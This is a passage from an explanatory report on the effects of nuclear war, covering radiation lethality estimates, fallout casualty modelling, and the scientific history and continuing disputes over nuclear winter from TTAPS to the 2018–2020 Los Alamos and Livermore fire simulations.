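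All of these figures cover only the first 30 days, so they leave out later deaths from injuries, hunger or cancer. OTA reported that analysts had not yet even properly formulated the question of whether a country could recover, and it considered such incalculable effects at least as important as the deaths in its tables. OTA also concluded, according to Physics Today's *An assessment of the effects of nuclear war*, that the uncertainty might help to deter war, since no government could confidently predict the consequences of even a limited attack.

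The Air Force also knew about the problem and sponsored a 20-page RAND study of it, *Fatality uncertainties in limited nuclear war* (1977). Casualty estimates still depend on assumptions about shelter, despite better computers. In a later report on weapons designed to explode underground, the National Academies found that casualties from a given weapon could vary by a factor of 4 to 8 depending on the shelter assumed.

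### How much radiation kills half the people?

Researchers can't measure the human LD50, the dose that kills half the people exposed, in a laboratory because they can't deliberately give people lethal doses. US officials had used 450 rads since the end of the Second World War. (For fallout, a rad is roughly equal to a rem.) In 1960 the radiation researchers Eugene Cronkite and Victor Bond estimated 350 rads for people without antibiotics or transfusions, after comparing blood changes in Marshall Islanders after the Bravo test with those in irradiated dogs.

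In *Acute Radiation Mortality in a Nuclear War*, the physicist Joseph Rotblat (1986) proposed a much lower LD50 of 220 rads. He pointed out that earlier estimates relied on animals and a few accident victims, many of whom had received extensive medical treatment. Treatment raises the apparent LD50 because it keeps people alive after doses that would otherwise kill them. Researchers had rejected the largest body of human evidence, from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Rotblat got his figure by reanalysing the Hiroshima deaths after physicists had recalculated the radiation doses in the two cities.

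Daugherty and colleagues suggested that the figure was so low because radiation had combined with the bombing's other effects. Many victims had burns or wounds and little medical care, and the cause of death was often unclear. The lower LD50 may still be right for survivors close to an explosion, who would be in much the same condition. It is less clearly right for uninjured people hundreds of miles downwind, although they too might be cold, hungry and without a doctor.

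In 1979 OTA had described recovery from 250 rems as probable. Seven years later, Daugherty and colleagues used 250 as one of three possible values for the LD50, along with 350 and 450. They approximated the death rate as a straight line, based on the work of Cronkite and Bond, who thought that deaths would begin at about 200 rads and reach half at 350. This implies:

share who die = 0.5 + (*D* − LD50) / 300

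*D* is the dose a person receives, and the share cannot go below 0 or above 1. Applied to the earlier example and to a place with less fallout, the formula gives:

| Outdoor dose | Protection factor | Dose received | Deaths if LD50 is 450 | Deaths if LD50 is 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 10 | 450 | 50% | 100% |
| 4,500 | 3 | 1,500 | 100% | 100% |
| 1,200 | 10 | 120 | 0% | 7% |
| 1,200 | 3 | 400 | 33% | 100% |

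If the population is split evenly between the two levels of protection, the lower LD50 raises deaths from 75 percent to 100 percent in the more contaminated place and from 17 percent to 53 percent in the less contaminated one. The choice of LD50 therefore matters most towards the edges of the fallout, where many people would receive doses that might or might not kill them.

### The 1986 recalculation

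Daugherty and colleagues then calculated the deaths from a full counterforce attack themselves. In their scenario, nearly 3,000 warheads with a total yield of about 1,340 Mt, perhaps a third of the warheads on Soviet long-range forces, struck 1,215 targets. Each silo and launch control centre received a low airburst and a groundburst of 0.5 Mt. Each bomber base received one groundburst, plus 14 airbursts around it to catch aircraft that had just taken off. They assumed a protection factor of 3 for half the population and 10 for the other half. They estimated that between 13 and 34 million people would die, depending on the winds, the LD50, the cancer risk and the casualty model for blast and burns.

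The lowest of these figures was close to the highest in the Pentagon's range of 3.2 to 16.3 million for comprehensive attacks. Daugherty and colleagues traced the Pentagon's low end to its optimistic view of shelter. At the high end, the Pentagon had assumed about as much shelter as they did, but it had also:

- used the overpressure model, without the larger fires of the conflagration model
- set the LD50 at 450
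- ignored deaths from cancer
- left out most command posts, nuclear weapons stores and naval ports

The Pentagon's choice of March winds worked in the other direction, because it increased the deaths from the attack on the silos.

When the two groups used similar assumptions, they got similar answers. For an attack on silos alone, with an LD50 of 450 and cancer deaths excluded, Daugherty and colleagues calculated 4.9 million deaths with February winds, and the Pentagon had calculated 5.6 million with March winds. This is good evidence that the dispute was about inputs and not arithmetic, but weaker evidence that either figure was right, because Daugherty and colleagues took their fallout model, WSEG-10, and their wind data from the Defense Department. WSEG-10 also tends to overestimate contaminated areas, so the fallout deaths in both ranges could be too high.

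Other omissions would make the 1986 range too low. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Air Force moved bombers to 40 civilian airports, many of them near large cities, but Daugherty and colleagues did not include such airports among their targets. They also left out deaths from hunger, exposure and disease, which they thought could equal or exceed the deaths they had counted.

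## How was nuclear winter first estimated, and why so late?

American officials had known since 1945 that nuclear weapons could burn cities, and a 1950 forest fire in western Canada hinted at what the smoke might do. Smoke from the fire spread across the continent, and a few days later the temperature in Washington, D.C. was several degrees lower than forecast. Levi and Rothman (1985), in *Nuclear winter*, cite this fire as a small-scale analogue of a nuclear war's smoke. Yet nobody calculated how much sunlight the smoke from a nuclear war would block until 1982, when the two superpowers already had more than 50,000 warheads.

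### Ozone and dust, but no smoke

Planners' focus on blast explains part of the delay. According to the National Academies' *Evolution of Knowledge About Long-Term Nuclear Effects*, an appendix to a 1985 report, researchers who did study fire looked at the damage on the ground, not at the smoke that drifted away. Two reports in the mid-1960s, from the Hudson Institute and RAND, mentioned that smoke might severely affect the climate, but neither quantified the effect. Robert Ayres, who wrote the Hudson report, thought very severe environmental effects were possible but didn't have the data to make a convincing case.

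Atmospheric scientists were meanwhile studying other effects of nuclear war. The National Research Council's *Long-term worldwide effects of multiple nuclear-weapons detonations* (1975), the National Academy of Sciences study mentioned earlier, considered a war of about 10,000 Mt and concentrated on the ozone layer. Atomic Archive's *Worldwide Effects of Nuclear War*, a copy of a government summary, puts the production of ozone-destroying nitric oxide at up to 5,000 tonnes per megaton. At that rate the whole war would produce up to 50 million tonnes, enough by the study's estimate to remove 30 to 70 percent of the ozone over the Northern Hemisphere.

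The study was much less alarming about climate. It concluded that dust from the explosions would probably cool the Earth no more than the eruption of Krakatau had in 1883, which was only slightly, but noted that this estimate was highly uncertain. A volcano is a reasonable stand-in for dust but produces hardly any soot, so the comparison gave nobody a reason to ask about burning cities. The difference matters because soot absorbs sunlight, while dust mostly scatters it, and much of the scattered light still reaches the ground.

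In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and colleagues revived interest in dust when they proposed that a worldwide dust cloud raised by an asteroid had killed off the dinosaurs. William Moran, a retired vice admiral, saw the parallel with nuclear explosions and started discussions at the National Research Council, which held meetings in December 1981 and April 1982.

### How Crutzen and Birks came upon smoke

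In the autumn of 1981 the journal *Ambio* asked Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist working in West Germany, for an article on nuclear war. Crutzen invited John Birks, a visiting American chemist, to help. According to *A Tribute to Paul Crutzen (1933–2021)* (Fishman, Birks and colleagues, 2023), they planned only to update the ozone estimate, using a scenario of about 6,000 Mt, and were surprised when their model showed no ozone loss. The scenario contained only modern weapons of less than 1 Mt, whose fireballs don't reach the stratosphere. At lower altitudes, nitrogen oxides help to make ozone, an ingredient of smog.

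Paul Crutzen and John Birks asked whether a nuclear war would cover the Northern Hemisphere in poisonous smog. Fires would add to the smog, and Crutzen already knew a good deal about fires from studying forest burning in Brazil. They assumed that a million square kilometres of forest would burn and looked up what forest fires emit. Most of the papers on forest fires focused on smoke, which mattered because it would block the sunlight that smog needs to form. When they accounted for the smoke, they found that it could block as much as 99 percent of the sunlight.

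The discovery was partly luck. If the scenario had used the larger bombs of the 1960s, the calculation would have shown the expected ozone loss, and Crutzen and Birks would have had less reason to look further. The loss did return when they added some explosions of a few megatons each. The American Institute of Physics gives a slightly different account, in which Crutzen reviewed the 1975 study and worried that it had neglected smoke and smog. In both accounts, the crucial knowledge came from research on forests rather than weapons.

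Crutzen and Birks published *The Atmosphere after a Nuclear War: Twilight at Noon* in June 1982. They suggested that city fires might produce even more smoke than forest fires, but they didn't estimate how far temperatures would fall. Richard Turco's group was able to do that. At the National Research Council's April meeting, Turco had presented calculations about nuclear dust, based partly on his colleagues' work on the asteroid. Those at the meeting also heard about the smoke, and Turco's group added it to their model.

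### From burning cities to blocked sunlight

Every estimate of nuclear winter begins with a source term, the amount of soot that enters the atmosphere. It is a product of five numbers:

soot = *A* × *F* × *b* × *e* × *r*

*A* is the area burned, *F* is the fuel per unit of area, *b* is the share of the fuel that burns, *e* is the soot produced per unit of fuel burned and *r* is the share that reaches the stratosphere.

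The early studies used a slightly different version. They counted all the smoke, of which soot is only the black part. For the last factor they used the share of smoke left after "black rain", which can fall from the cloud above a large fire, as it did at Hiroshima. Levi and Rothman break down the main estimate by Turco's group like this:

| | Area burned (km²) | Fuel per m² | Share burned | Smoke per unit of fuel | Left after rain | Smoke (million tonnes) |
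|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer city | 228,000 | 30 kg | 50% | 4.5% | 75% | 115 |
| Inner city | 12,000 | 100 kg | 100% | 2.3% | 50% | 14 |
| Forest | 500,000 | 20 kg | 25% | 3.2% | 100% | 81 |

The product is simple to calculate, but the errors in its factors multiply too. For the outer parts of cities, Levi and Rothman gave ranges that spanned a factor of four each for the area, the burnable fuel and the smoke per unit of fuel, and a factor of two for the rain. If all four numbers were at the top of their ranges, there would be 128 times as much smoke as if they were all at the bottom. After combining the uncertainties statistically, Levi and Rothman put the total between 4 and 318 million tonnes. In 2025 the National Academies still considered the amount of soot per unit of fuel highly uncertain.

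To see what the soot would do, suppose that 150 million tonnes spreads evenly over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres. That comes to about 0.3 grams per square metre. The share of direct sunlight that gets through is:

share = e^(−*k* × *m* / cos θ)

Here *m* is the mass of soot above each square metre, θ is the sun's angle from the vertical and *k* measures how strongly the particles absorb light. Levi and Rothman give 2 to 5 square metres per gram for smoke, and say it could be higher for smoke rich in carbon. With *k* at 5, these are the results:

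| Soot | Mass per m² | Light left, sun overhead | Light left, sun 30° above the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million tonnes | 0.29 g | 23% | 5% |
| 5 million tonnes | 0.01 g | 95% | 91% |

With *k* at 2, the larger amount of soot would let through 55 percent of the light from an overhead sun, and the smaller amount 98 percent. The formula leaves out scattering, which would send some of the light back into space. The dimming depends heavily on the source term. With 150 million tonnes of soot, the world would be dark for much of the day, while most people would hardly notice the dimming from 5 million tonnes, an amount that some later studies used for a war between India and Pakistan.

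### The 1983 study

*Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983) contains the first estimate of how much the smoke would cool the Earth. People usually call the study TTAPS, after the initials of Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan. The group had previously studied volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and dust storms on Mars.

Their main scenario was a war of 5,000 Mt, with 1,000 Mt aimed at cities and industry and the rest at military targets. It put 960 million tonnes of dust and about 225 million tonnes of smoke into the air, including some smoke from long-smouldering fires. Cities received a fifth of the yield but produced about 60 percent of the smoke.

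The one-dimensional climate model represented the whole atmosphere as a single column of air and calculated how light and heat moved up and down it. It had no winds to carry smoke, so the group assumed that the smoke spread at once over the whole Northern Hemisphere. Its main runs also had no oceans, so nothing stored the summer's heat.

Temperatures on this dry planet fell by about 30 °C within 20 days and were still below normal a year later. Scouras, Ice and Proper (2024), in *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?*, give the low point as about −20 °C over land. The group knew that leaving out the oceans exaggerated the cooling. From a separate run with an ocean surface, they estimated that real temperature drops would be about 30 percent smaller in the middle of continents (about 21 °C) and 70 percent smaller near coasts (about 9 °C).

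Other scenarios separated the effects of smoke and dust. Dust alone lowered the temperature by at most 7 °C. Smoke without dust caused severe cooling, but the cooling ended sooner because the model's fires left most of their smoke in the lower atmosphere, where rain normally removes particles within weeks, while the fireballs carried much of the fine dust into the stratosphere.

The most disputed scenario used only 100 Mt, all on city centres, and produced cooling as sharp as the 5,000 Mt war did. Many people inferred a threshold for nuclear winter of about 100 Mt. In an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) argued for cutting the world's arsenals below the level that could cause a climatic catastrophe. According to Scouras and colleagues, he put that level between 500 and 2,000 warheads.

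Levi and Rothman showed how much this result depended on its assumptions. For the 100 Mt attack, TTAPS had doubled both the fuel in city centres and the share of each city that counted as its centre, and had more than doubled the smoke left over from each tonne of fuel. Together these changes raised the smoke nearly tenfold. The attack would also have to burn the centres of about a thousand cities, home to more than 500 million people. The 100 Mt figure is a threshold only if we measure the war in megatons, which are a poor guide to smoke because a much larger attack on missile silos in empty country might produce far less.

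The main scenario also assumed more burning than was likely. Levi and Rothman calculated that burning its 240,000 square kilometres of city would require spreading 1,000 Mt evenly over virtually every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed world. In a real war, the areas burned by many warheads would overlap, since American planners might have aimed 60 at Moscow alone. Levi and Rothman kept the 240,000 figure as an upper limit but called it very improbable.

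### Oceans, seasons and height

Three-dimensional models soon replaced the single-column model. Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov ran the first in Moscow in 1983, and groups at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado and the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory in California followed. These early models were crude. Two held the smoke in one place and calculated how the winds would change, while the third moved the smoke with normal winds. They generally predicted less cooling than TTAPS because they included oceans, even though they assumed at least as much smoke.

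By 1985 some models let the smoke and the winds affect each other. The Livermore group simulated the release of 150 million tonnes of smoke from five points in North America, Europe and the Soviet Union. In July, land under the smoke cooled by as much as 30 to 35 °C, but temperatures hardly changed across large parts of the globe. After about a month the smoke had spread almost as evenly as TTAPS had assumed. With a tenth of the smoke, only a few spots cooled, by a few degrees.

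Researchers at Los Alamos, the other main weapons laboratory, found that smoke could rise into the stratosphere even if the fires themselves didn't carry it there, which made the problem worse. They simulated the release of 170 million tonnes of smoke 2 to 5 kilometres above the ground. In the July simulation, the sun heated the smoke, the warm air rose, and some of the smoke climbed to between 15 and 25 kilometres, above the reach of rain. This process is called self-lofting. After about three weeks, ten times as much smoke remained as in a run without self-lofting. In January, only three times as much remained.

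The smoke's starting height also affected the cooling. In one set of one-dimensional model runs, the surface cooled by 32 °C when the smoke was spread evenly up to 10 kilometres, and by 22 °C when most of it lay near the ground. Smoke high in the atmosphere blocks sunlight above most of the water vapour and carbon dioxide that keep the surface warm. Smoke below these gases cannot cool the surface nearly as much, and a thin, low layer might even warm the ground slightly.

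The best-known downward revision came in 1986, when Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research published *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* in *Foreign Affairs*. In their model, northern land cooled by an average of roughly 10 to 15 °C after a July war, and much less after a January one. They thought "nuclear fall" would be a better name, and considered the apocalyptic version of the theory extremely improbable. They also rejected a sharp threshold, which removed much of the basis for Sagan's target for arms cuts. The milder result came mainly from better treatment of oceans, seasons, winds and rain, not from finding that cities would produce little smoke.

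SCOPE, the international study published the same year, aimed for estimates between the best and worst cases. It found that in the warmer half of the year, land under dense smoke could become 20 to 40 °C colder than normal within days. After a winter war, the first few weeks might be hard to tell from an unusually severe winter. These figures are not directly comparable with Thompson and Schneider's much milder ones, because they describe particular places under thick smoke, whereas Thompson and Schneider averaged over whole continents.

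In 1990 the five TTAPS scientists reviewed the subject in *Climate and Smoke*. Scouras and colleagues report that the improved models of the early 1990s gave average drops of 10 to 20 °C over land. One study also found that the sea could still be up to 5 °C colder 20 months after the smoke entered the air. The main estimates line up as follows:

| Estimate | Model | Cooling over land |
|---|---|---|
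| TTAPS, 1983 | One column, no oceans | about 30 °C |
| TTAPS, 1983, corrected for oceans | Same | about 21 °C inland, 9 °C on coasts |
| Livermore, mid-1980s | Three-dimensional, July | up to 30–35 °C under smoke |
| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | Three-dimensional, July | roughly 10–15 °C on average |
| Early 1990s | Three-dimensional, improved oceans | 10–20 °C on average |

Later studies did not support the famous figure of 30 °C or more as an average cooling. But TTAPS had already corrected for the oceans in 1983, which brought its figure close to the later range, so the estimates fell less than they appear to if we compare only the headline figures. Even 10 °C is a large drop. After the volcano Tambora erupted in 1815, the Northern Hemisphere's average temperature fell by less than 1 °C, and it snowed in New England the following June.

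### How much did the smoke estimates change?

Smoke estimates changed less than the climate models, mainly because there were so few new measurements. The clearest change was in the estimate for forest fires. TTAPS had assumed that 500,000 square kilometres of forest would burn. A detailed study in 1985 put the maximum at 70,000 for a 4,100 Mt attack on targets outside cities, even at the driest time of year. With the other factors unchanged, this would cut forest smoke from 81 million to about 11 million tonnes, and total smoke by a third.

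The National Research Council's 1985 report, *The Effects on the Atmosphere of a Major Nuclear Exchange*, estimated that a 6,500 Mt war would produce 180 million tonnes of smoke, with a range from 20 to 650 million. This war was somewhat larger than the one in TTAPS, with 1,500 Mt falling in or near about a thousand of the largest cities. The committee assumed that half of the smoke from city fires would wash out early, but admitted that it had little evidence for this. Climate models couldn't determine how much would wash out because, as the National Academies noted, they could not yet represent in detail the cloud processes that remove most particles from the air.

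The similar totals, 225 and 180 million tonnes, do not independently confirm each other. Turco, Toon and Birks all sat on the committee, and Turco, Ackerman and Crutzen also helped write the SCOPE volume. Such panels were bound to include the people who knew most about the subject, but a shared assumption about how much burns in a city could pass from one report to the next untested. The climate results have better support, because several separate teams found strong cooling when they put that much smoke into their own models.

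### Was the science too uncertain to use?

The best-known critic was Edward Teller, the Livermore physicist who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb. Ross (2025) recounts in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* that Teller argued there were too many uncertainties to know whether a war could cool the planet, though he didn't directly deny it. He also called Sagan a "propagandizer".

Some reviewers of the National Research Council's report went nearly as far, suggesting that the only valid conclusion was that nobody could yet calculate the effects. In a summary that Knox (1984) circulated at Livermore, the committee replied that with so much at stake, it might be unwise to wait for a strong scientific case before publishing tentative results, and that readers might take a report without conclusions as a refutation. The committee therefore published its numbers but declined to endorse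 any of them with confidence, and concluded only that there was a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone. Knox was relieved that the report was as good as it was, though he thought it understated the uncertainty about smoke from fires.

The committee seems to have had the stronger argument. Teller was right that the error bars were enormous, but they extended in both directions. A range of 20 to 650 million tonnes is a poor basis for either a forecast or an assumption that nothing much would happen. The uncertainty is a strong reason to doubt precise claims, such as a threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads.

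Another objection was that bombers burned dozens of cities in the Second World War, and nobody noticed a change in the climate. City fires may make much less smoke than TTAPS assumed, or black rain may remove nearly all of it, but the war is a weak test of either possibility. American bombers burned about 460 square kilometres of Japanese cities, while TTAPS assumed more than 500 times that area. By the outer-city figures in the table, the Japanese fires would have left only about 230,000 tonnes of smoke in the air, spread over several months. TTAPS would not have predicted a noticeable cooling from that.

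Critics also disliked how the theory reached the public. Sagan described it in *Parade*, a Sunday magazine, and at a conference in the autumn of 1983, about two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) gives an unfriendly account of the publicity, including the theory that reporters back from the American invasion of Grenada had run short of news. Publicizing the work before publishing it was unusual and probably made some people trust Sagan less, but it has no bearing on how much smoke a burning city produces. The group had also circulated a draft to other scientists that spring.

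Governments mostly used the theory to support what they already wanted. According to Scouras and colleagues, Soviet officials cited it against American plans for limited nuclear war, and President Reagan cited it in favour of missile defence. The Pentagon told Congress in 1985 that the theory only strengthened the case for the existing policy of deterring nuclear war. Leon Gouré, a political scientist who testified to Congress, saw no public sign that the theory had changed Soviet military doctrine or civil defence either.

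Ross argues that opinion has generally divided by employer, with university and civilian scientists finding severe effects and weapons scientists doubting them. This fits Teller and Sagan well, but the modelling of the 1980s less well. Scientists at Livermore produced one of the early simulations with severe cooling, and scientists at Los Alamos helped to find the self-lofting that made the smoke last longer. Thompson and Schneider, who made the best-known reduction in the estimates, worked at a civilian research centre.

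### What the Kuwait oil fires tested

In early 1991 Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait set fire to more than 600 oil wells. Sagan had warned in January that smoke from such fires might rise high enough to disrupt farming in South Asia. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist, replied that the smoke would stay low and rain would wash it out within days.

Singer was much closer to the truth. Peter Hobbs and Lawrence Radke flew instruments through the smoke that spring and published the results in *Science* in 1992. The smoke absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight in parts of the Persian Gulf region, but Hobbs and Radke thought its global effect was probably insignificant. The fires gave off fewer particles than expected, and the smoke was less black, didn't rise very high and didn't stay up for long. Sagan later conceded in *The Demon-Haunted World* that little of it had reached the stratosphere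 and that Asia had escaped the damage.

The fires tested Sagan's forecast and some of the numbers that were multiplied together to estimate soot. They confirmed that thick smoke darkens and cools the land beneath it, but also showed that experts could overestimate how much soot burning oil would produce and how long it would last, even for a fuel known for its black smoke.

The 1991 Kuwait oil fires were a much weaker test of nuclear winter. Hobbs and Radke measured about 3,400 tonnes of soot a day. Even if every well had kept burning at that rate until firefighters put out the last one in November, the fires would have produced less than a million tonnes over nearly nine months, well under a hundredth of the 150 million tonnes in the example above. The heat also came from hundreds of separate jets scattered across the desert, whereas a mass fire sends up a single column of hot air. The plume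 over Hamburg in 1943 reached an estimated 13 kilometres, around the base of the stratosphere.

The prediction of self-lofting matched the Kuwait fires less well. In the Los Alamos model, smoke started at only 2 to 5 kilometres and the sun lifted it from there. Much of the Kuwaiti smoke began at similar heights, under a strong sun, but stayed in the lower atmosphere. The model could still be right about a nuclear war, because a narrow plume mixes with clean air at its edges far more quickly than a cloud the size of a continent. But nobody has observed a smoke cloud that large, and the Kuwaiti smoke came down before it could form one.

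## Why do scientists still disagree about nuclear winter?

Scientists on both sides agree that if enough soot reached the stratosphere, the whole planet would cool for years. They disagree about whether burning cities would send that much soot so high. Nobody has good measurements of how much there is to burn in most modern cities, so it is hard to estimate how hot the fires would get or how high the smoke would rise.

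### A small war with global effects

Few people worked on nuclear winter in the 1990s. Research revived in 2007, when Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, joined Toon and Turco from the TTAPS group to study a war between India and Pakistan. *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) simulated 100 Hiroshima-size bombs falling on subtropical cities. Together, the bombs had less than 0.03 percent of the world arsenal's explosive yield, but the climate model showed significant cooling and less rain for years. The strong subtropical sun heated the smoke, which made it rise far above the weather.

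Toon's team estimated the soot separately. Hess (2020), a retired atmospheric scientist, compares the two sides in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* and explains the team's method. They assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, as at Hiroshima, and estimated the fuel from population density. Most of their data came from richer countries, so they halved the result. They also assumed that rain would remove 20 percent of the soot early on, which left about 5 million tonnes. The National Research Council's 1985 committee had assumed that rain would remove half.

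In 2014 a team led by Michael Mills at the National Center for Atmospheric Research repeated the calculation with a model that also covered atmospheric chemistry, oceans and sea ice (UCAR, *Regional nuclear war would have global reach*, 2014). In the simulation, average surface temperatures fell to their lowest in 1,000 years, and frost shortened growing seasons by up to 40 days. The soot also heated the stratosphere, which sped up the reactions that destroy ozone. Populated areas lost 20 to 50 percent of their ozone. The effects could last more than two decades because the oceans had lost so much heat.

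Scientists disagree partly about what to call a nuclear winter. Hess uses the term for this result, but Robock and colleagues had described theirs as less dramatic than the nuclear winters in earlier simulations of a superpower war.

### What would 150 million tonnes do?

*Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) modelled a much larger war, in which 4,400 weapons of 100 kt each explode over urban areas. The total yield is 440 Mt, less than a tenth of that in the main TTAPS scenario. The study used 150 million tonnes of soot, rather than an earlier estimate of 180 million, to allow for more rain. It spread the soot evenly over both countries at heights of about 9 to 13.5 kilometres during one week in May.

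In the simulation, only 30 to 40 percent of normal sunlight reached the ground for the first six months. A year after the war, the world was 9.5 °C colder on average, about twice the difference between today and the last ice age. Summer temperatures were below freezing over much of the Northern Hemisphere. Sunlight took about ten years to recover, and temperatures took longer.

Robock had run the same war through an older climate model in 2007. The newer model had nearly three times as many layers of atmosphere, and its soot particles could stick together, grow and fall out. If soot leaves the stratosphere at a steady rate, the share still there after *t* years is:

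share left = e^(−*t*/τ)

Here τ is the time it takes for the amount of soot to fall to 37 percent of its starting value. It was 4.6 years in the older model and 3.5 in the newer one. For the older model, the formula gives about 17 million tonnes after ten years, close to the 19 million that remained in the simulation. For the newer model it gives about 9 million, but fewer than 2 million remained, because the particles kept growing and fell faster and faster. Even so, the newer model was slightly colder for the first few years, partly because each tonne of its soot blocked more light.

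The agreement between the two models is good evidence about how the climate would respond to that much soot. It doesn't show that a war would produce that much, because the modellers chose the amount of soot and its starting height in both cases.

### From cooling to famine

In 2022 Robock's group and partners in several countries estimated how many people would starve. They put the cooling from six wars into crop and fishery models, and worked out how many calories each country would have once its stored food had run out:

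| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Yield of each | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 15 kt | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 | 15 kt | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 | 50 kt | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 | 100 kt | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 | 100 kt | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 | 100 kt | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

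The widely quoted figure of 5 billion deaths, out of a population of 6.7 billion, comes from the war in the last row. In that war, calories from crops fall by about 90 percent within three or four years. Even the 7 percent drop in the smallest war would be the largest since records began in 1961.

These totals depend on how people behave, much as fallout deaths depended on shelter. The group assumed that all international food trade would stop, that each country would ration its food to keep as many people alive as possible, and that people would eat half of the grain normally fed to livestock. On those assumptions, 2.5 billion people starve with 47 million tonnes of soot. But the same simulated harvests would feed everyone if countries shared all food equally, wasted none and ate all the crops they now grow for animals. Neither outcome seems likely. Some researchers think that seaweed, relocated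 crops and other emergency foods could prevent many of the deaths even in the largest war, provided countries kept trading.

Newer studies have added other effects. Xu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*, describe simulations from 2025 in which including chlorine and bromine from burning city materials raised the estimated ozone loss after a regional war from about 25 to about 40 percent. They calculate that the extra ultraviolet light could cause up to 75,000 more skin cancer deaths over a century in the United States, China and Russia. After the 150-million-tonne war they find up to 17,000 fewer, because the soot would shade people for years. But they assume that the population and its habits stay the same, so the figure for the larger war mostly covers people who would have died according to the famine study.

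All these results start from soot already high in the atmosphere. If burning cities produced much less soot, or if it stayed at low altitude, the estimates of famine and ozone loss would be smaller.

### The Los Alamos challenge

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos examined that starting assumption. They used the same India–Pakistan war as Mills and the same family of climate model. When they placed 5 million tonnes of soot at 9 to 13 kilometres, they got about the same cooling as earlier studies. They then simulated the fireball, the fire and the rising smoke to see how high the soot would go:

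| | Mills and colleagues, 2014 | Reisner and colleagues, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | 3.7 million tonnes |
| Starting height | 9–13.5 km, chosen in advance | mostly below 9 km, simulated |
| Value of τ | 8.4 years | 4.2 years |
| Effect on temperature | could last more than 20 years | small, detectable for up to 5 years |

Reisner and colleagues concluded that such a war was highly unlikely to cause significant global cooling. Since the two teams agree about how the climate responds to soot and their soot totals differ by only a quarter, most of the difference in their predicted cooling must come from how high the soot rises. In simulation, rain removed 78 percent of the low-lying soot within two months.

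The similar soot totals are partly a coincidence. The Los Alamos team assumed much less fuel than Toon's, but also assumed that all the carbon that burned would turn into soot, although real fires convert only a few percent. They describe this as an upper bound, which is true for the amount of soot but not for the climate effect, because a fire with little fuel gives off little heat, and heat carries the smoke upwards.

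### How much is there to burn?

The Los Alamos team modeled their fire on a suburb of Atlanta because they had good data on its buildings and plants and, as employees of a weapons laboratory, were reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. According to *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020), the site was the area around the East Lake country club.

In a comment published in 2019, Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen objected that the area simulated at Los Alamos was a poor stand-in for the centre of an Indian or Pakistani city. A common rule for a firestorm, drawn from the Second World War, requires at least 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, with half the buildings burning at once and a wind below 3.6 metres per second. The three critics calculated that the Los Alamos simulation had between 1.4 and 9.1 kilograms per square metre, depending on which part of the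 area they counted. As Hess reports, that is less than a tenth of the fuel in any of the 100 urban areas in the critics' own studies.

A rough calculation shows that their own figure of five million tonnes of soot is high. Spread over 100 fires of 13 square kilometres each, it comes to nearly 4 kilograms per square metre, or nearly 5 before rain removes some of it. Even if the fires turned 4.5 percent of their fuel into soot, the highest share that TTAPS used for smoke of all kinds, each square metre would have to hold more than 100 kilograms of fuel, and all of it would have to burn. TTAPS assumed that much fuel only for city centres. Such loads are possible, since parts of Hamburg held 120 to 470 kilograms per square metre in 1943, but Hamburg's buildings contained a lot of wood.

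In their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al.* (2019), Reisner and colleagues accepted that their original simulated fire was not a firestorm. They reran the model with fuel loads of 40 and about 720 kilograms per square metre, and the heavier load produced a firestorm. But they argued that firestorms were unlikely in dense Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete. A concrete building can collapse on its contents and cut off the air, so the contents smoulder and open flames burn only in a ring around the wreckage.

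That argument is plausible, though it rests partly on Google Earth data. Toon's team relied on population figures and foreign databases. Neither side had surveyed what was inside the buildings, and Hess points out that little data exists on fuel in developing countries' cities. The National Academies also found that researchers know little about how rubble burns compared with standing buildings.

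The best evidence that fuel matters comes from another weapons laboratory, Livermore. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), Wagman and colleagues simulated individual fires in a weather model and fed the smoke into a global climate model. With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, rain quickly removed the soot and there was no global effect. With 160 kilograms and 100 firestorms at once, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about 4 years, compared with 8 to 15 in earlier studies. They could not say precisely how much the surface would cool because they were unsure of the smoke's composition. But their results suggest that the dispute about a regional war could depend largely on whether cities such as Karachi and Mumbai contain closer to 10 or 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre.

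### How high would the smoke go?

The 2019 comment also criticised the wind and the dry air in the Los Alamos simulation. Reisner and colleagues replied that their wind speed was 2.4 metres per second, slow enough for a firestorm, so the wind turned out to be a minor issue. The dry air was a more serious objection, because water vapour releases heat when it condenses in a rising plume, and that heat pushes the plume higher, as in a thunderstorm. Reisner and colleagues agreed that this needed more research.

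Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, did some of that research in 2022. Dry air cools by about 10 °C for every kilometre it rises, while the air around it is only about 6 °C colder per kilometre. A plume therefore loses about 4 °C of its extra warmth with each kilometre and stops when none is left:

height gained in km = extra warmth in °C / (10 − 6)

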